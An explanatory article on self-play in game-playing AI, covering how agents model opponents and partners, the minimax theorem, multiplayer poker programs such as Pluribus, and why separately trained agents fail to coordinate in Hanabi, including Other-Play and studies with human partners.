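# Self-play as a model of other agents, and where it fails with humans

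## What does an agent assume about others when it learns by playing itself?

In self-play, a game-playing program trains by supplying its own opponents and partners. Either one learner controls all the players, or it plays against current and past copies of itself. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, self-play has produced programs stronger than any human player.

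Self-play gives the agent a model of other players. An agent that has only played copies of itself will act as if a stranger chose moves by the agent's own rule. This is the self-play assumption. It comes from training, where that rule also chose the other player's moves, and not from a belief that someone wrote into the program. How much harm it does depends a good deal on the kind of game.

### A game with two moves

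*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) presents two small games that will serve as the running example. In each, a machine first chooses left or right. A person sees that choice and also chooses left or right, and the game ends with one of four scores.

In the competitive version, the machine wants a high number and the person wants a low one. If the machine goes right, the person can choose between 3 and 7, and will presumably choose 3. If it goes left, the person could hold it to less than 3, so the machine goes right and expects a 3. In the cooperative version, both players receive the number. The left branch now contains both the best result in the game, 8, and the worst, 1. The machine goes left and counts on the person to pick the 8.

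A policy is the rule by which a player picks an action, or a probability for each action, from what it has observed. The machine's policy here is either "right" or "left", while the person's policy gives a reply to each of those two moves. The reward a player can expect when it uses policy a and the others use b is u(a, b). A best response to b is a policy a that maximizes u(a, b). An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. "Go right" and "always take the lower number" form an equilibrium of the competitive game, as do "go left" and "always take the higher number" in the cooperative game.

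The competitive version is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, the exploitability of a policy is the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain against it beyond the equilibrium result. The cooperative version is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. Most dealings between people fit neither description. Games in which interests partly agree and partly clash are called mixed-motive games, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which two prisoners serve two years each if both lie and seven each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the liar eight. Each prisoner serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve seven years instead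 of two.

### The loop, from checkers to AlphaZero

In July 1959, Samuel described in IBM's journal a checkers program that learned in this way. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. It then worked backwards through the tree of moves, on the assumption that the opponent would always try to minimise the machine's score. It could not just head for the position with the highest score because, as Samuel noted, getting there "would require the cooperation of the opponent".

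To improve the weights, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after about three of these the program made a drastic change to Alpha's formula to get it unstuck. After 28 games, the program was described as "a better-than-average player".

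Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used a neural network instead of the weighted sum to play backgammon. The network scored every legal move, and the program played the best one for whichever side was to move. After each move, the training rule shifted the estimate for the earlier position towards the estimate for the next. At the end of the game, it used the actual result instead of the next estimate. The network started with random weights, so both sides played randomly at first, and the first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. The network still learned to play sensibly. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

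AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, runs the same loop with a search inside it. Its network takes a board position and puts out two things: a list **p** of probabilities, one for each move, and a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). For every move of a training game, by either side, the program runs a search guided by the network, and the search yields a better list of move probabilities, **π**. When the game is over, the rules give the actual result z. Training then changes the network's weights θ so as to reduce

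l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the last keeps the weights small. The next games use the new weights. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better targets to train on.

Self-play programs differ in which version of themselves they play against. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its games with the best version so far and replaced it only when a newer one won more than 55% of the games between them, which is similar to how Samuel's program used Beta. AlphaZero always uses the latest weights.

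### Two places where the copy stands in

Most obviously, the agent assumes that the other player follows its own policy, because that policy plays both sides in training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play in a common-payoff game as a search for the pair of policies that maximises J(a, b), the reward the two players share. The learner chooses both policies. When it then plays with a stranger who follows some policy h, the team earns J(a, h), which training never measured. This matters even if the agent doesn't plan ahead. TD-Gammon's estimate of a position is in effect a forecast of what happens if copies of TD-Gammon play out the rest of the game.

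AlphaZero also plays itself inside its search tree. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, and Silver and colleagues describe each search as a series of simulated games of self-play. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows a path down the tree. At each step, the program favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and uses the network to estimate its value. It then uses that estimate to update the running average for every move along the path (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The effort of a search is measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move.

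Half the moves along any such path belong to the opponent, and in ordinary self-play the program predicts them by drawing moves from its own policy network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe this method in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* and add that it makes sense as long as the policy really is playing itself. They needed a search that anticipated a different player, so they used that player's network at that player's turns. Their most faithful version also simulated the other player's search, which multiplied the computation by the size of that search. Ordinary self-play avoids this extra computation because it reuses the program's own network.

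In Samuel's program, Alpha already used its own scoring formula to pick both sides' moves when it looked ahead. In the running example, the machine likewise predicts the person's reply to "left" by working out what it would do in the person's place, and it writes down 8.

### Why the method appeals

Self-play needs no records of human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that nobody could write good rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn to judge them, at first from databases of games and later from self-play alone. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that after three days of training from random play, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and, once fully trained, lost none of 100 games to it.

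Human records also contain human mistakes. For about thirty years, backgammon experts played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, which a few top players then tried. By the time Tesauro wrote about this, slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A player learns little from an opponent who is much stronger or much weaker, and a copy is always about as good as the learner. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls this "a perfect curriculum", which slightly overstates the benefit. *MAESTRO* (2023) points out that agents can cycle through the same strategies when they forget how to beat their own earlier versions. The usual remedy is to keep those versions and play against a mixture of them, though this means playing many games against opponents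 that are now too weak. The mixture adds variety, but all the opponents still come from the same learner.

### How a person differs from the copy

People make mistakes. If a person goes right by mistake in the competitive game, the machine gets 7 instead of the 3 it expected. If a person goes left by mistake in the cooperative game, both players get 1, when the machine expected 8. The machine misjudged the person equally in both games, but was worse off only in the cooperative one. In each case the person was less skilled than the machine assumed, and in two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy is safe against that difference.

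An opponent's errors can still spoil the learning. Samuel's program, Alpha, trained against Beta, a slightly older version of itself, and he found that it "was frequently fooled by bad play on the part of its opponent". After each move, Alpha compared its earlier estimate of the position with a later one. If the later estimate was better, it gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour. It did this even when the position had improved because Beta had blundered. Samuel's remedy was to make smaller corrections when the estimate rose than when it fell.

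Two players can fail to coordinate without either making an error if they have learned different conventions. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partner uses it too, like driving on the left. Suppose that in the cooperative game both players move at once, and that they get 8 if they go the same way and 1 if they do not. One training run may settle on left and another on right, and each will always score 8 with its own copy. A player from one run paired with a player from the other will always score 1. Some conventions are far harder to guess. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from others, Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A person who practised Hanabi would become more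 skilful but would not learn that code.

Finally, people may want, know or be able to do different things from the machine. The person in the cooperative game may not have seen which way the machine went, may have no way of reaching the 8, or may have a private reason to prefer another ending. A copy of the machine playing in that person's place has the machine's knowledge and aims instead. This difference is easy to miss in board games because the two sides are nearly alike. Samuel could store every checkers position as if Black were to move, which almost halved the memory he needed. In other tasks, one policy may not work for both agents even in training. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two agents that must walk to two different landmarks, which they cannot learn to do if both must follow the same policy. Telling each agent which one it is can help in principle, though in practice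 a single network may have difficulty representing several distinct strategies.

### Situations that copies never produce

The copies also determine which situations come up in training. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a program might explore only a narrow part of the possible positions and develop "some horrible strategy" that works well enough against itself within that part. Researchers had already seen this problem in checkers and Go. Dice protected TD-Gammon by leading it to positions that its own moves would not have reached. AlphaZero plays games without dice, so its training procedure adds random noise to its move probabilities instead.

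Self-play with added noise can discover much of what people play. Silver and colleagues took the twelve most common chess openings in a large online database of human games and found that AlphaZero had discovered all of them and played each one often during training. But noise mostly produces small departures from what the agent's copies already do, while a person can deliberately play very differently. Wang and colleagues beat a superhuman Go program with an adversarial policy, one trained only to defeat that program, even though the policy itself loses to human amateurs. This is an example of distribution shift, a gap between the situations in training and those in use, which an agent trained by self-play faces to some degree in every game with a person.

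### How researchers test for the difference

The simplest test, cross-play, pairs agents from separate training runs and needs no people. If the runs used the same method and differ only in their random starting points, the agents have about the same skill and exactly the same goals. A high score in self-play but a low score in cross-play therefore suggests that their conventions clash.

Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with a new partner with no time to adapt. Hu and colleagues ask which learning method designers should all adopt so that their agents work together at first meeting, given that the designers cannot confer about particular games. The partner has therefore usually been trained with the same method. In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, teammates may come from anywhere, as when a robot joins an existing soccer team, and the agent often has to learn about them as it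 plays.

Testing how an agent plays with people requires either people or a substitute. Behaviour cloning creates a substitute through supervised learning, by training a model on recorded human play to predict the action the human took in each situation. Such a model is called a human proxy when it stands in for people in tests. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings in two and trained a model on each part, one as a practice partner for the agent and the other as the proxy used to evaluate it.

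## When is it safe to assume that the opponent plays like you?

Self-play trains an agent against its own policy, but real opponents rarely use that policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this may not matter because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose one player picks a row in a table of numbers and the other, at the same moment, picks a column. The column player then pays the row player the number in that cell. If the number is negative, the row player pays instead.

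| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom row | −2 | 1 |

A row player who always plays the top row will lose 1 every time to an opponent who notices and switches to column 2. Always playing the bottom row is worse, since the row player then loses 2 whenever the opponent plays column 1. The row player can do better by choosing at random. If the row player plays the top row with probability p, the average payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against column 1, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 3/7, where both are 1/7. Mixing the columns gives the same average, so the row player earns 1/7 per game on average whatever the opponent does. The opponent can hold the row player to that average by playing column 1 with probability 2/7.

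By the minimax theorem, what one player can guarantee always equals what the other can hold them to, in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. If x stands for the row player's probabilities, y for the column player's and u(x, y) for the row player's average payoff, then

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

The number v is the value of the game, here 1/7.

An equilibrium policy averages at least v against any opponent. Let x\* and y\* form an equilibrium. The column player gains whatever the row player loses, so y\*, as a best response to x\*, leaves the row player with the lowest possible payoff. For any other reply y, u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) = v. So if self-play has reached an equilibrium, the agent's copy is already the most damaging opponent it could meet, and the agent will average at least v even against a stranger who plays nothing like the copy.

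The guarantee concerns averages, and v can be negative. The column player in this game loses 1/7 per round even with perfect play. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) points out that an equilibrium player will not lose on average if neither side has an advantage under the rules, or if the players alternate sides. The guaranteed result may still not be a big win, since the 3/7 policy earns the same 1/7 from a clumsy opponent as from a perfect one. In larger games, though, opponents can make bad moves that increase the equilibrium player's winnings. Suppose the table had a third column with payoffs 4 and 2. An opponent who picked it against the 3/7 policy would lose 20/7 on average. An equilibrium player beats people by profiting from such mistakes.

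### Equilibria from separate training runs

A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, and two training runs may find different ones. Say that one run produces the pair (x₁, y₁) and another produces (x₂, y₂). If x₁ then plays against y₂,

u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂)

The left inequality holds because no reply gives x₁ a lower payoff than y₁ does, and the right one holds because no policy gets a higher payoff against y₂ than x₂ does. Pairing x₂ with y₁ gives the same chain in the opposite direction, so all four payoffs are equal, and x₁ and y₂ also form an equilibrium. Game theorists call this property interchangeability. Two laboratories can therefore train poker programs independently, and neither program will be at a disadvantage because it found a different equilibrium.

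*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) points out that coordination games lack this property. If two players have to go the same way, "both left" and "both right" are both equilibria, but a player who learned to go left will fail with one who learned to go right.

### A floor in one game and a ceiling in the other

The same reasoning explains the two small games of Carroll and colleagues. In the competitive game, the machine goes right on the assumption that the person will pick the 3 over the 7. That is the most damaging reply, so the machine earns at least 3, and if the person slips with probability e, it earns 3 + 4e on average. In the cooperative game, the machine goes left on the assumption that the person will pick the 8. That is the most helpful reply, so the machine earns at most 8, and the same slips lower its average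 to 8 − 7e.

A perfect copy is therefore the hardest opponent and the best partner the machine could have. A cautious machine would go right in the cooperative game too, because the lowest number, 1, is on the left. A machine trained by self-play has no reason to go right, because a copy that has learned the game never picks the 1.

Carroll and colleagues proposed this as the reason programs trained without people had beaten experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. The explanation is good, but it assumes that the programs were close to equilibrium.

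### When training misses the equilibrium

Self-play doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors against itself plays rock too often. The next version will favour paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the program never gets any better. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the problem to an assumption of transitivity, that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. Such cycles are common in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves.

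The table above has the same problem. When the row player favours the top row, the column player moves to column 2. The bottom row then becomes more attractive to the row player, and the column player returns to column 1. In the experiments in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), plain self-play on matching pennies, a similar game, circled the equilibrium without settling on it. If training stops anywhere on such a circle, an opponent can exploit the resulting policy.

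One remedy for this cycling is fictitious play, in which each new version is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones. The exploitability of that average shrinks towards zero. Another remedy is to penalise the program for straying too far from random play. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared seven learning algorithms on five two-player games with hidden information, in 7,000 training runs. Policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to more reward, matched or beat algorithms designed specifically to find equilibria. They worked best with a randomness bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, much larger than the defaults of 0 to 0.01 in popular software libraries. Plain self-play's bad reputation may therefore be partly due to poor settings, though four of the five games were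 quite similar.

Even a well-trained network only approximates an equilibrium, and exploitability measures how far off it is. In the table, a row player who uses each row half the time has an exploitability of 1/7, because an opponent can hold that player to 0 by choosing column 2. Rudolph and colleagues chose games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Networks trained with one of the policy-gradient methods had an exploitability of about 0.14 in a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves and 0.20 in a version of the board game Hex. An exploitability of 0.20 is equivalent to losing 60 games out of 100 to the best possible opponent. Solvers that store a separate entry for every situation reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two games.

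Nobody can store such a table for Go or Stratego, a board game in which the players hide the ranks of their pieces. The evidence for these larger games is mostly match results. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that combined self-play with search and beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by a large margin. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play in a two-player strategy game with hidden information. Its agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores don't establish whether the agent was exploitable. Even a perfect equilibrium player loses some games when information is hidden, and a program can beat top players while still having weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for Dota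 2 and StarCraft 2 also beat top players at first, but people learned to beat them with more practice. In Go, Wang and colleagues needed an opponent trained for the purpose to find the weakness.

### Three or more players

An equilibrium only rules out gains by one player who changes policy alone. That covers the whole opposition in a two-player game, but in a three-player game, a player's two opponents could still gain by changing their policies together.

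MacQueen and Wright show this with a game they call Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. Player 0 gets 0 if it defends and loses one point per attacker if it relaxes. If player 1 attacks player 0 while player 2 attacks player 1, player 2 takes a point from player 1, and the same holds with their roles reversed. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes, the other two attack each other, and everybody gets 0. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0 instead, player 0 loses two points even though its own strategy hasn't changed.

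Player 0's opponents can hurt it without acting together. If only player 1 switches to attacking player 0, player 1 takes a point from player 0 and loses one to player 2, for a net score of zero. Player 0 ends up down a point and player 2 up one. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gives up goes to the other, but here player 1's pointless move hurts player 0 and helps player 2.

Equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Every equilibrium spaces the players evenly, but there are infinitely many ways to do so. If each player works out an equilibrium independently, the chosen spots will probably not be evenly spaced.

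### Poker with six players

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They aimed to beat strong humans consistently, rather than to find an equilibrium.

Pluribus computed its basic strategy, the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play and using no human games. It used a form of counterfactual regret minimization. After each practice hand, the program calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, given every player's current strategy. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called regret, and then played actions with more regret more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy over all of training converges to an equilibrium, but this isn't guaranteed with six players. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, which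 would have cost about $144 to rent.

Pluribus also searches ahead during a game, and in this search it only partly assumes that others will play as it does. Brown and Sandholm explain why with rock-paper-scissors. If a search assumes that the opponent will choose each move a third of the time, every move is worth 0, and "always rock" looks as good as any other strategy. A real opponent would switch to paper. So where the search stops, Pluribus lets each player choose between four ways of continuing: the blueprint, and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced plan then scores badly, because an opponent can choose a continuation that exploits it.

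In the first test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths per hand with a standard error of 15. Both results were statistically significant, the first only narrowly. Players in the first test kept the same aliases throughout, so the professionals could track each opponent's habits. Pluribus never adapted to the professionals, but its win rate stayed fairly steady, which suggests that they did not find a weakness in that time.

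MacQueen and Wright's explanation is that some multiplayer games are close to a bundle of separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players. Let δ be the largest error in any player's payoff when such a bundle replaces the real game, and let γ be the most a player could gain by deviating within one of the two-player games. With n players, a strategy learned by self-play then loses at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ against new opponents. In a three-player version of Leduc poker, a toy game with eight cards, they found average values of 0.009 for δ and 0.004 for γ, which gives a limit of about 0.026. Both values were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, where partners depend on conventions. They conjecture that good players of Texas hold'em also stay in a part of the game that is nearly a bundle of two-player games. But the limit they measured in Leduc covers only opponents who also trained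 by self-play, so it might not hold against a person with odd habits.

Searching during play adds another risk. In two-player zero-sum games, suitable methods can refine a blueprint without making it more exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, tested refinement with three players. Without a check, it noticeably increased the most that any one player could gain by deviating in 12% of updates in Leduc and 80% in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game. They derived an upper limit on the increase, which a program can compute before it acts, and kept the blueprint whenever the limit was too high. This check blocked every harmful update and still accepted 86% of the standard updates in Leduc. It does not restore von Neumann's floor, because it limits what one player can gain by switching, not what the program can lose when several opponents change at once.

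### Taking more from weak opponents

An equilibrium player is safe but may earn far less than it could. Suppose the column player in the table always picks column 1. The 3/7 policy earns 1/7 per game, while always playing the top row would earn 3. But always playing the top row would lose 1 per game if the opponent switched to column 2.

The row player can compromise by raising the probability of the top row from 3/7 to 3/7 + d. This raises the average payoff against column 1 by 5d and lowers the guaranteed minimum by 2d. A player willing to risk 0.1 per game can set d to 0.05 and gain 0.25 per game as long as the opponent keeps to column 1.

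Pluribus made no such adjustments, partly because the known methods needed too many hands. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to use the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It practised against past versions of itself and deliberately weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. In two-player Leduc poker, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from these weak players, and about half as much when the researchers hid the earlier hands from it. It did just as well against weak players it had not met in training, and came close to breaking even with an equilibrium player. The last result is weak evidence that the program is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses in its opponent.

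*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that puts a hard limit on how much it can lose by trying to exploit an opponent's habits. The program counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations, and treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only when chance is an unlikely explanation. It then computes a reply to an opponent who shows this habit part of the time and otherwise plays as well as possible. Before using the reply, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and discards the reply if that amount exceeds a set limit.

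With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc, the program gained 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play, averaged over 24 scripted opponents. A player who knew each opponent's policy in advance would have gained 1.169. A simpler rule, which played an all-out reply to the opponent's suspected habit half the time, gained slightly more, 0.227, but a clever opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand from it. Li and Huang also tested an opponent that pretended to be weak before attacking. It cost their program 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

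The calculation requires a game small enough to search completely, and evidence about the opponent accumulates slowly. People tend to make small errors in many situations rather than a large error in one. Confirming that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10% takes around a thousand observations of that kind of situation, and 800 hands provide only tens. The program had begun to exploit only one of 12 opponents with small errors spread throughout their play after 800 hands, and seven after 5,000.

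## Why do agents trained separately fail to cooperate?

In common-payoff games, unlike two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium policies from separate training runs are often not interchangeable.

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues show this with a game for two players who cannot communicate. Each player pulls one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, each receives its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

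Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, whichever its early random choices favoured, and then scores 1 in every game with its own copy. A second training run probably settles on a different lever. Agents from the two runs match with probability 1/9, so their expected score together is about 0.11.

Two strangers would do better with the 0.9 lever. Nothing in the rules distinguishes the other nine levers from each other, but the 0.9 lever is unique. If both players reason this way, they get 0.9, about eight times what they could expect from guessing among the nine. Self-play never finds this answer, because players who train together can always score higher by agreeing on another lever.

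The 0.9 lever is the better choice only if enough partners also choose it. Suppose a share q of partners do, and the rest each pull one of the other nine at random. The 0.9 lever then earns 0.9q on average and any other lever earns (1 − q)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better when q is above about 11%. With a partner known to come from self-play, it earns nothing. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that an agent trained to team up with a population of self-play agents would learn to pull one of the nine at random. The case for choosing 0.9 therefore depends on the assumption behind zero-shot coordination that the partner's designer faced the same problem and adopted the same method.

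### Hanabi and its secret codes

In Hanabi, two to five players win or lose together. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card it places, so a perfect game scores 25. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and sees their partner's hand but never their own.

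On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A played card goes on its colour's stack if it is next in the sequence. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The team starts with eight hint tokens. Giving a hint uses one, and discarding a card or completing a stack with a 5 adds one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that has it. The game ends when the lives run out, when all the stacks are complete, or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck is empty.

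It usually takes two hints to tell a player exactly what a card is, and there aren't enough hint tokens to do that for every card. Good teams therefore make a hint mean more than its literal content. Two people might agree to hint only at cards that are ready to play, so that "green" means "green, and you can play it".

Self-play also finds such agreements, but they may be unrelated to the hint's literal meaning. If a blue hint comes before a useful discard slightly more often than other hints, training strengthens both the hint and the response until the two agents share a code. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a particular colour to make its partner discard its first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), teams of separately trained agents scored just above zero.

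### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, is self-play with the partner's labels shuffled. The shuffles are symmetries of the game, meaning ways of relabelling its situations, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine equal levers in the lever game is a symmetry, as is any of the 120 reshufflings of the five colours in Hanabi.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies a and b with the highest shared reward J(a, b). Other-Play looks for the pair that maximises

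E_φ [ J(a, φ(b)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, each with the same probability, and φ(b) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. If a and b both pull the same lever from among the nine, φ(b) pulls any of the nine with equal probability, and the objective comes to 1/9. If both pull the 0.9 lever, no relabelling moves it and the objective is 0.9.

The argument that this is the best rule to agree on takes two steps. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so J(a, b) = J(φ(a), φ(b)). It follows that shuffling one player's labels at random gives the same average as shuffling both players' labels independently:

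E_φ [ J(a, φ(b)) ] = E_φ₁,φ₂ [ J(φ₁(a), φ₂(b)) ]

The right-hand side describes two agents, trained separately, that learned equivalent policies but broke the symmetries in different ways. Suppose two designers have agreed on a learning method but have no shared names for the levers or colours. Their method cannot favour a policy over a relabelled copy of it, so it must produce all the copies equally often. The right-hand side therefore equals what the two designers' agents will earn together, and Other-Play maximises it. If one designer uses Other-Play, the other has no reason to use anything else.

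This is easy to implement. Before each training game, the program randomly shuffles the colours separately for each player. One player's blue may be the other's red, so a code such as "blue means discard your first card" no longer works and training doesn't reinforce it.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best method for learning Hanabi by self-play. They also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each method they trained 12 agents, using four network designs and three random starting points, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

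| Training method | Score with itself | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores are nearly identical, so they don't predict the collapse in the first row. Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Among agents trained with Other-Play, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complex and found more varied strategies.

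Colour shuffling doesn't prevent a code in which every colour hint means the same thing, because it doesn't matter which colour the partner sees. For example, one agent trained with Other-Play used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues tested whether Other-Play also helps with people by recruiting 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent, in random order, and was told nothing about either. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that a lucky deal could not favour either agent.

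People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues let these teams keep their points. The usual rule gives them zero, which would have capped the average at 13.75 with the Other-Play agent and 3.75 with the self-play agent.

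The self-play agent was a much better partner than the agents in the first row of the table. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point. Its cross-play score was close to the Other-Play agent's, but it scored almost 12 points less with people than in cross-play. Different runs of one method can all arrive at the same conventions, but these may be conventions that no person would guess.

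Hu and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they trained agents in groups. Two separate groups of four scored about 20 points with each other, but only because they seldom gave colour hints, which the two groups used in quite different ways. People found these agents hard to play with.

The Other-Play agent's score of 15.75 is respectable. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, and 15 for the best hand-written program with human partners. The website figure is only a rough guide, because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, according to *The Hanabi Challenge*.

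### The same score, but a worse partner

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it better. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each partner without knowing which was which. Half started with Other-Play and half with SmartBot. Participants filled in a questionnaire after every game and compared the two partners at the end.

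Scores did not differ significantly between the partners (p = 0.71), but people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which partner they preferred, trusted, understood and thought the better player. They were split on the eighth, about mental effort, and some found Other-Play less effort only because they had given up on it. After several ignored hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

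Scoring higher with Other-Play did not make participants prefer it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play much more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players have their own conventions and expect a partner to follow them. Siu and colleagues note that Other-Play assumes its partner has also prepared to play with strangers, whereas human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

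### Ties that symmetry cannot break

Other-Play can fail even when all the agents use it. Hu and colleagues' argument for the method assumes that only one policy maximises the objective, up to relabelling, but Treutlein and colleagues found a simple game in which this is false.

In each of two rounds, two players each choose one of two levers. They gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. Without shared labels for the levers, they can only choose at random in the first round, so they match half the time. If they match, both can repeat their lever in the second round, or both can switch. If they don't, they choose at random again. Either plan earns an average of 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, and Other-Play rates them equally. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a match, they always miss in the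 second round, and the average for that round falls to −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues found in experiments that some training runs learned to repeat and others to switch. They suspect that such ties between plans also explain part of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play.

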